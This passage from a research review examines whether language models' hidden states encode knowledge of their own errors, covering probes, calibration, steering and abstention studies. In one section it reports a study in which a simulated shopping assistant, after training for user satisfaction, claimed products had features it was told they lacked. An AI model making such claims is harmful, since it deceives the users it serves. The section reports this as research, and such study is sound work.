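For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. These missing answers limit what repeated sampling can achieve. Choosing the sample that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the missing answers had been among the candidates.

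The comparison favours the probe, however, because it was trained on labelled answers and the external scores were not. P(True) was the best external score in every setting, and Kadavath and colleagues had already found that worked examples improve it. Gekhman and colleagues call their gap a lower bound, since a better internal score could widen it. But their definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and they tested only three, so a better external score could narrow the gap. The right answers they added came from a database and the wrong ones came from the model, so the probe may have responded partly to how cleanly a name was written.

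*Revealing economic facts* (2025) found a similar gap between hidden states and output for numbers. A linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the text output did, especially for less common statistics. This held for models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, including a reasoning model. Labels can improve such estimates without revealing any hidden knowledge. If a model's written figures were always 20% too high, for example, a few labelled cases would be enough to correct them. But the paper also found gains on statistics for which the linear model had no labels, which are harder to explain this way.

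### How the choice of output score changes the verdict

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, fitted a difference-in-means direction to right and wrong answers to 50 questions and scored new answers by their position along it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions with four options, choosing answers by this score was right 59% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 80% for Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 46% and 48% using the models' output scores.

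Those output scores came from cloze scoring, which compares the average log-probability of the words in each option. Another method labels the options with letters in the prompt and picks the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability.

Cloze scoring, like any score based on the probability of a whole string, can penalize a right option for its wording, because different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. Having the model answer with an option's letter removes most of this competition and also lets the model compare the options before it chooses. Some of the apparent surplus of knowledge in the hidden states may therefore reflect the weakness of cloze scoring. The choice of output score clearly mattered in the tests by Gekhman and colleagues, where the probe's lead over P(True) for Llama was much smaller than its lead over two scores based on the probability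 of the answer.

The largest gains were on TruthfulQA. Across five models, a direction fitted to 50 of its questions picked the right answer 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% for cloze scoring. A direction fitted to ARC-Challenge instead gained only 5 to 13 points over cloze scoring in the three models tested, which is consistent with the finding that the directions for different tasks are nearly perpendicular. Right answers in TruthfulQA often deny a popular claim, as in "Nothing happens". Fifty examples may be enough to fit a direction to that style, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from detecting truth.

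The direction also failed on answers that a model had written itself. Armstrong and colleagues used the ARC direction to choose among five generated answers to trivia questions. This gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's ordinary answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. They attribute the failure to the difference in format between short exam options and free-form replies.

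### Adding hidden states to a strong output score

A fairer method starts with the best available output score and measures how much the hidden states improve it:

gain = AUROC(output information + hidden state) − AUROC(output information)

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built an output predictor for each of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The predictor used the prompt, the answer's identity, form and text, and signals such as token probabilities and agreement among samples. They then added a score from a probe on the hidden states about 70% of the way through the layers. The predictor and the probe learned from the same labelled answers.

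On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the gain was 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. When Li and colleagues also gave the output predictor Llama's full response, Llama's gain fell to 0.039 (95% interval 0.026 to 0.052). The hidden states therefore contained a little extra information about errors.

In another task, the models had to recall catalogue codes for software weaknesses and attack techniques, and the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. These small gains are weak evidence about the hidden states, because the test left almost no room for improvement. An answer counted as wrong if it contained a code that doesn't exist. The same code could appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier could memorize which codes were invented. For Qwen, a classifier given only the codes reached an AUROC of 0.983.

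*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similarly small gain over features of the prompt. Hidden states predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately across all questions and 2.5 points less accurately on obscure ones, but both differences were within the noise. The paper argues that a model's late hidden states must encode its decision to refuse, because they produce that decision. Correctness also depends on the world, so a model need not represent it.

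Much of what a probe detects may simply be the output confidence at an earlier stage of the computation. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured this overlap with partial correlations. Suppose that a probe's score *P*, the model's prediction error *L* and the uncertainty of its output *U* are all correlated. The correlation between *P* and *L* that remains after controlling for *U* is

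*r* = (*r*_PL − *r*_PU *r*_LU) / √[(1 − *r*_PU²)(1 − *r*_LU²)]

If a probe's correlation with the error is 0.5, and the probe and the error each have a correlation of 0.6 with the output's uncertainty, the correlation between probe and error after controlling for that uncertainty is (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64, or 0.22. More than half of the probe's apparent success is shared with the output.

In GPT-2, controlling for the top token's probability and the length of the hidden-state vector reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Also controlling for the entropy of the token distribution reduced it to 0.211. Across 14 models, the standard controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, with a range of 44% to 76%.

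The strength of the remaining signal depended on the network's design and training. In the Pythia family, three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads ended with a correlation of about 0.10, while six other designs kept correlations between 0.21 and 0.38. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the signal formed early and then disappeared as training continued, even though the model kept getting better at predicting text.

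Carmichael's target was the loss on each token, which also rises with harmless differences in wording. The 60% figure is therefore not an estimate of how much of a truth probe's signal comes from output confidence. But the remaining signal was somewhat useful on questions with factual answers. When a probe trained on Wikipedia text flagged 20% of answers, it caught about one in eight of the errors that output confidence missed.

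Hidden states can also be useful when they add no information beyond the output, because reading them takes less computation than sampling several answers. Ghosh and colleagues compared confidence scores on 842 questions. Their probe needed only one pass over each question, and its Brier score of 0.152 was close to the 0.147 for agreement among ten sampled answers.

### Better ranking or a better scale

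A probe can improve on a model's stated confidence by ranking answers better or by putting the same ranking on a more accurate scale. Only better ranking requires information that the stated number lacks. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events from retrieved articles. Their probe combined hidden states from across the prompt and the reasoning, and its improvement came almost entirely from a better scale.

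| Score, on 3,020 forecasts | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.093 |
| Probe | 0.756 | 0.044 |

The probe had half the calibration error of the model's stated confidence but was no better at ranking forecasts. The probe could learn the right scale from labelled forecasts, while the stated confidence was uncorrected. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 were right 44% of the time. A table that replaced 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44 would correct these errors without access to hidden states. Developers could also train the model to state better numbers, as Xi and colleagues did with a probe's scores.

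In two other models, probes also ranked the same kind of forecasts better than stated confidence did. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence. For the related GLM-4.7-Flash, it was 0.768 compared with 0.669. Some of the reasoning that these probes read already mentioned the final answer or a probability. After Sarfati and colleagues removed such cases, the probe's advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash (−0.006 to 0.111), so only the first is clearly above zero.

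They ran a tougher comparison on 145 competition mathematics problems, with four attempts at each. This time the probe competed with the best of several output scores, some of them rescaled with labelled examples:

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best output score | ECE, probe | ECE, best output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason and to state its confidence accurately | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

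The extra training more than halved the probe's advantage in ranking answers and left the output better calibrated than the probe. But the probe still ranked answers better, so rescaling can't account for all of its advantage. The result is stronger because the probe was tested on problems different from those it was trained on.

Sarfati and colleagues also removed one news article at a time from the forecasting prompts to look for changes missing from the written reasoning. In 107 of the 460 cases where this moved the stated probability by more than five points, the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those cases. The hidden states therefore reflected an influence that was missing from the reasoning, but a user could also have detected it by comparing the stated probabilities.

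### Whether a model's own hidden states are special

A probe that predicts a model's errors may be detecting how hard a question is for any model. To test this, researchers can try to predict the same errors from the hidden states of a second model that reads the same questions. If those states work equally well, the probe does not depend on anything that only the first model represents.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran this test with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and a model designed to represent text. Each probe used the hidden state at the end of a question to predict whether a particular model would answer correctly. On three sets of factual questions, Llama's and Qwen's own states gave no clear advantage. Gemma's own states improved the AUROC by about 0.02, but they were often the best at predicting the other models' success as well, so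 they may just represent questions better. In mathematics, no model's own states helped.

Two models usually succeed or fail on the same questions, with agreement of about 80% on the factual sets. A probe can therefore predict Llama's success from signs that Gemma will succeed. Ashuach and colleagues repeated the test using only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states now had an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 in all nine combinations of model and question set. There was still no consistent advantage in mathematics.

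This is evidence that models represent something specific to their own factual memory, but it's a weak signal. Ashuach and colleagues also report each advantage as a share of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score:

share = (own AUROC − best outside AUROC) / (1 − best outside AUROC)

The shares range from 3.2% to 6.8%. These shares and the differences in AUROC imply that the best outside probes scored roughly 0.48 to 0.56 on these questions, and the models' own probes roughly 0.50 to 0.57. These are averages over layers, and the own probes' advantage was larger in later layers. The selection of questions also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage, because any sign of the other model's success now points to the wrong answer.

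In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained whole language models to predict correctness. When Llama 3 70B was trained to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5 72B, trained to predict Llama's correctness in the same way, reached 78.2%. They conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness. But Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would do about as well as either model. These accuracies are therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge, because neither model clearly learned to identify Llama's errors from the question.

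With the answers included, Qwen was better than Llama at judging Llama's answers, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the graded answers of eight different models. It judged Llama 3.1 8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a version trained only on Llama's answers and 0.807 for Llama's P(True). A well-trained outside judge may therefore catch more errors than asking the model itself. The experiment didn't include a probe on Llama's hidden states, so it doesn't show whether a probe would do better than the outside judge.

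### Recall and truth

Even a signal specific to one model may not be about truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned. A model that has often read "Obama" near "Chicago" can use that association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but the same association can lead it to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" wrongly with "Chicago". For an unfamiliar name such as Brenda Johnston, the model has no strong association, so its answer is a guess.

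To separate these kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the person's name to later tokens and measured how much the predicted answer changed. If it changed more than it did on average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Kind of error | Number | AUROC of existing detectors | Refusal rate after training to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
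| Associated, as with Obama and Chicago | 1,406 | 0.48 to 0.69 | 33% |
| Unassociated, as with Brenda Johnston | 7,381 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 82% |

Part of this contrast comes from the classification, since Cheang and colleagues labeled errors as associated when those errors relied on the name in the same way as correct answers. But they also disturbed the hidden states directly, without blocking attention, and again found that associated errors behaved like correct recall.

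Average results can hide this weakness. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's mistakes. A detector with an AUROC of 0.60 on them and 0.90 on the others would have an overall AUROC of

0.16 × 0.60 + 0.84 × 0.90 = 0.85

Users may encounter associated errors, the difficult kind, more often than that share suggests. These errors made up 29% of mistakes about the people and things with the most Wikipedia views. Users are also likely to trust a confident answer on these subjects.

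The Volvo question is a partial counterexample. "BMW" is a wrong answer based on a strong association with "B58", yet the probe ranked it below both right answers. The probe used the hidden state from after the model had processed a candidate answer, which may have let the network compare the answer with other things it had learned. One example can't show how often this happens.

The false statements in many tests are also easier to detect than real errors. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and got almost the same accuracy. But the original false statements included "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", and others were made by replacing a correct value with a random one. A model would rarely write such sentences, so a classifier can do well by detecting that they are implausible.

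Servedio and colleagues therefore used the model to select false statements. For each fact, they inserted every alternative value into the sentence and measured its perplexity, which is low when a model assigns the text a high probability. They favoured the more likely falsehoods and dropped facts for which the true sentence was not among the most likely versions, since the model had probably never learned those. They built another dataset from the model's own answers to ordinary questions. The earlier findings held up only in part, and the classifiers had difficulty with the statements the models had generated.

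### The comparison that would settle it

Li and colleagues came closest to measuring how much information hidden states add to the output, but they tested two fairly small models on cybersecurity questions. A decisive experiment would train an output predictor and a probe on the same graded answers, then test both on the same new ones. The output predictor should have everything an operator can obtain, including verdicts from prompts with lettered or true-or-false options, token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement among samples. Researchers should also try a probe on another model's hidden states to find out how much of any gain depends on using the model that wrote the answer.

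The test should use errors the model itself made, and report those caused by strong but misleading associations separately from guesses about unfamiliar names. Some of the test should compare right and wrong answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, so that detecting a question's difficulty doesn't help. Both predictors should also be tested on subjects absent from their training, because a gain that disappears there would be of little use on questions nobody has graded.

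Most of the evidence comes from models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models may put more of what they represent into their output, or they may just represent more. Outsiders can test this on the largest open models, but only the developers can read the hidden states of the leading closed ones. If reading hidden states in such models improved AUROC by only a few thousandths over using the output, the main reason to keep doing it would be to save computation. A large gain on misleading associations would mean that the output leaves out information about the errors users are least likely to notice.

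## Does the model use its internal confidence?

A signal in the hidden states can predict wrong answers without affecting what the model writes. Such a signal only correlates with the model's reliability. If increasing the signal made the model hedge or decline to answer, the signal would do some of what doubt does in a person, and would come closer to meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use.

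Whether a model uses its internal confidence also affects what developers should fix. If it does, making that confidence more accurate should improve the model's behaviour. Otherwise, the improvement would have no effect until further training connected the signal to the output. Steering along truth directions has had mixed effects on answers, so the most direct evidence comes from experiments on answer confidence.

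### Three ways to intervene

If steering a model with a "high confidence" vector makes it abstain less often, something the vector changes must influence abstention, though the vector may change several things at once.

Activation patching copies a hidden state at a single position and layer from one run into another. For example, researchers might copy a hidden state from a run with low stated confidence into a run with high stated confidence. If the stated confidence in the second run falls, the copied state carried information about confidence.

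Blocking attention sets the attention weights between two positions to zero, so that one can't read information directly from the other. If the output changes, the model was using that information. If the output doesn't change, the information may have reached it by another route.

### Confidence and the choice to abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence determines when models decline to answer. They turned SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, into multiple-choice questions with four options, and gave 1,000 of them to each of four models. They recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option and rescaled it using a separate set of graded answers. In another run, they showed each model its answer and asked it to state its confidence. They then repeated the questions with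 a fifth option, to abstain.

GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer everything and 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. Its token confidence from the earlier run, before abstaining was an option, helped to predict which questions it would decline:

P(abstain) = σ(2.75 − 4.87 × confidence)

The chance of abstaining works out to 69% at a confidence of 0.4 and 24% at 0.8. Confidence had about ten times as much effect as the difficulty of the question, its wording or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text.

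To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B. They used questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it had the option to abstain. To build the steering vector, they averaged the hidden states over 25 questions where Gemma strongly preferred its best option to abstaining, then subtracted the average over 25 questions where that preference was weak. Adding or subtracting this vector in layers 30 to 40 produced abstention rates from 7.0% to 66.5%, compared with about 28% without steering.

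The vector controls abstention, but it may not represent confidence alone. It contrasts a strong preference for answering with a weak one, so it could partly represent a tendency to pick option 5. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect came from moving probability between abstention and the real options. But this movement largely determines which option the model picks, so the estimate doesn't establish what the vector represents. A vector taken from the runs without a fifth option would be a cleaner test.

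Steering also shows that Gemma's abstentions targeted its errors poorly. When pushed hardest towards abstaining, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions with 59.2% accuracy. When pushed hardest towards answering, it answered 93% with 53.7% accuracy. If the second set of questions included all of the first, and Gemma's answers to those stayed the same, the additional answers were right about 51% of the time. Most of the answers Gemma withheld when pushed towards abstaining were therefore, as a group, not much less accurate than the ones it gave.

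In a final test, Kumaran and colleagues instructed the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold. A model with 80% confidence that followed this instruction would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold reached 80%. According to the fitted equations, at that confidence GPT-4o switched at a threshold of about 46%, Gemma at 54%, Qwen 80B at 67% and DeepSeek 671B at 76%. Both the instruction and the earlier confidence affected the choice, but the models often abstained even when their confidence exceeded the threshold. Gemma rarely abstained under the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

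### Which confidence guides the choice

Stated confidence was a poor guide to whether these models were right, but it still helped to predict abstention:

| Model | Abstention rate, no stated threshold | AUROC for correctness, token confidence | AUROC for correctness, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 0.68 | 0.56 |
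| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

In all four models, stated confidence and token confidence each improved the prediction of abstention after Kumaran and colleagues had accounted for the other. The two measures had correlations of only 0.32 to 0.43.

Token confidence and stated confidence could each reflect only part of a richer internal state. In Gemma, linear probes at the last token before the answer explained 58% of the variation in token confidence and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. Each probe's success was largely independent of the other confidence measure. A probe trained at the same position to predict whether the answer would be right had an AUROC of only 0.59. The part of its score that neither confidence measure explained predicted abstention at close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.51. There was therefore no sign that Gemma used separate information about which answers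 were right when it abstained.

The 0.59 comes from one model at one position, so it doesn't set a general limit on what hidden states contain. It is also unclear how well token confidence predicts correctness. Its AUROC across the four models was 0.81 to 0.90 on the questions used for rescaling, but 0.63 to 0.75 in the table. The difference is hard to explain because both sets of questions came from SimpleQA.

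Confidence also left much of Gemma's behaviour unexplained. The hidden states before the answer still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77 after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for both confidence measures. They collected these states before Gemma had the option to abstain, and they don't know what the additional information in them represents.

### Where stated confidence comes from

Earlier research on confidence inside models looked at the end of the computation. In 2024, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues identified neurons in the final feed-forward layer that regulate how strongly the model favours its top tokens. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of these neurons. Token frequency neurons move the output distribution towards or away from each token's overall frequency. Entropy neurons add to the hidden state along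 directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. This lengthens the vector, so the normalization step that follows shrinks its other components, including those that determine the logits. For example, halving logits of 4 and 2 changes the tokens' probabilities from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.73 and 0.27 without changing their order.

That work did not show how a model forms the confidence it states in words. Kumaran and colleagues studied this with trivia questions in Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained, in order, a question, the model's own answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and "Confidence:". If the hidden state at the line break already represents confidence, the model must have computed it before reading the request for a rating. Otherwise, the model might compute its confidence at the final colon by looking back at the question and answer.

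Steering at the line break changed the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon had its strongest effect in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. Steering at the token just before the answer also had no effect, although the hidden state there produces the answer's first token.

In the patching experiment, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's token embeddings with averages, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest category. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's hidden state recovered none. They then swapped the line break's hidden state between questions to check that it held more than the content of the answer. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one,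 and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-confidence question. Swaps between questions with similar confidence produced no such shift.

Blocking attention showed the route. With a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, the results were:

| Blocked link | Ratings changed | Layers where the effect peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Line break reading the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |
| Final colon reading the line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
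| Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10% | no clear effect beyond the control |
| Final colon reading the token after the line break (control) | about 10% | control |

The model therefore collects information from the answer at the line break in the middle layers, then moves it to the final colon several layers later. This is probably not the only route, since patching the line break restored only a quarter of the confidence. With the longer prompt, blocking the link from the final colon to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information passed through the instructions between them.

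Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models compute confidence automatically as they answer. The evidence that this happens automatically is weaker than the evidence that models store their confidence, because the prompt began with a statement that Gemma would see an answer it had given before. That might have led Gemma to evaluate the answer before it was asked for a rating.

The stored information is also more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. But stated confidence predicted correctness no better than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did (AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75).

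The main pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5 7B and on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, patching and swapping worked at the line break, but replacing the line break's hidden state with an average did not disrupt the rating. Tokens near the end of the model's reasoning also contained confidence information, so the final colon could receive it from those tokens.

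The stored signal may be useful for more than producing a rating. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found that it predicted whether a model would detect its own error, even after they accounted for stated confidence. It also predicted which errors the model could correct. Some of that information may be lost or distorted before it reaches the output. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a compact group of components that inflates stated confidence, and reports that intervening on these components improves calibration.

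### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compares the information a model has about its accuracy with the confidence it states. One probe was trained to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. In Qwen2.5 7B, the first probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and the second explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the directions were almost perpendicular.

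Ying and colleagues showed that probes with a low cosine similarity can still give similar readings. Miao and Ungar also compared groups of ten directions for each quantity and found the two groups almost as far apart as random ones. But they trained the two probes on different prompts, which could explain some of the separation. When they calculated both directions from the confidence-only prompt, using differences in means, the cosine similarity reached 0.26. The two quantities therefore seem weakly related, at least under that prompt.

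When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute this to reasoning that interferes with the model's assessment of its confidence. But the prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The result therefore can't show an effect of working through the problem, though it may show an effect of being asked to solve it.

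They then used steering to make the stated confidence match the accuracy probe. On mathematics questions, for example, a steering strength of −0.25 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence from 45.3% to 37.4%. If the probe predicts 37% accuracy for a question, the method chooses a strength close to −0.25. The results on mathematics were:

| Model | ECE, original stated confidence | ECE, after steering |
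|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

These are large gains, but the accuracy estimate comes from a probe trained on graded answers. A program could show that estimate to the user without steering the model. The experiment shows that the hidden states contain information the model could have used for a better rating, and that moving them along the confidence direction changes the rating. It doesn't show that the model normally uses that information when it gives a rating.

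### What training for approval changes

Training can also weaken the connection between a model's information and its claims. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested this with a simulated shopping assistant. A user asked for a product with a particular feature, and the researchers told the model that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked it, or nothing about it. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The share of replies from Llama 3 8B claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows:

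| Information given to the model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues measured the link between the information and the claims with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if one completely determines the other. With three kinds of information and three kinds of claim (present, absent or uncertain),

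V = √(χ² / 2*N*)

where *N* is the number of replies and χ² measures how far the counts differ from those of a model whose claims ignore the information. V fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the model had become confused by asking it multiple-choice questions about the feature and using its token probabilities as a measure of belief. These probabilities changed less than the model's claims did, and the correlation between the two weakened. The researchers conclude that the change was more a loss of commitment to reporting the truth than confusion about it.

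This measure of belief is an output probability, so the experiment compares two outputs and does not directly measure hidden states. The training also rewarded immediate satisfaction more narrowly than a developer normally would. Still, the experiment shows that information can affect a model's answers to one form of question but have little effect on its answers to another. Researchers may therefore need to retest whether a model uses its confidence after each round of training.

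### From multiple choice to free-form answers

The evidence suggests that a model's internal confidence influences whether it answers, but is only loosely tied to whether the answer is right. When the model states its confidence as a percentage, that figure is derived from the internal confidence and loses some of the information in it. Better calibration of the percentage would therefore not necessarily change when the model abstains.

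The evidence that models use their internal confidence is strongest in multiple-choice tests. The direct interventions used models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, and in the abstention experiment the model declined to answer by giving a single digit. In a free-form reply, a model can also hedge, ask a question or give only part of an answer.

Free-form tests give less support to the idea that models compare their confidence with a threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 short-answer questions and told them to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention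 by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should make models abstain more.

Poor information about their own accuracy can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether they would give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. Larger models may do better. Moon notes that the four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, they scored worse than a model that always abstains.

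Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the choice between answering and refusing inside ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters that wrote their own answers. Before the first token, the researchers subtracted the highest logit for starting a refusal from the highest logit for starting an answer. The sign of this difference matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. The difference also separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive, favouring an answer, for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

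Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small set of attention heads and feed-forward layers. Components in earlier layers pushed towards answering and later ones towards abstaining, often too weakly to reverse the choice. A classifier trained on these components' activity was 12.2 percentage points more accurate at deciding when to answer. The models therefore used only some of the information they had about unanswerable questions. It remains open whether they do the same with answer confidence, because a model can also be wrong about an answerable question.

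To settle the question for free-form answers, researchers could find a confidence direction in ordinary replies, using prompts that mention neither ratings nor abstention, and then steer along it in larger models that are free to answer, hedge, ask for clarification or look something up. If the model uses its internal confidence, lowering that confidence should make it check its answer more often, even when the prompt doesn't suggest ways to express doubt. Vectors of the same size that represent tone or a general tendency to refuse should not have this effect.

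Researchers would also have to grade the answers the model withholds, by making it answer those questions in a separate run. If steering towards doubt suppresses right and wrong answers equally, the model is using a signal that poorly predicts its accuracy. They could also vary the penalty for a mistake while holding the internal confidence fixed. A model that uses its confidence to decide should answer when the penalty is small and check or abstain when it is large.
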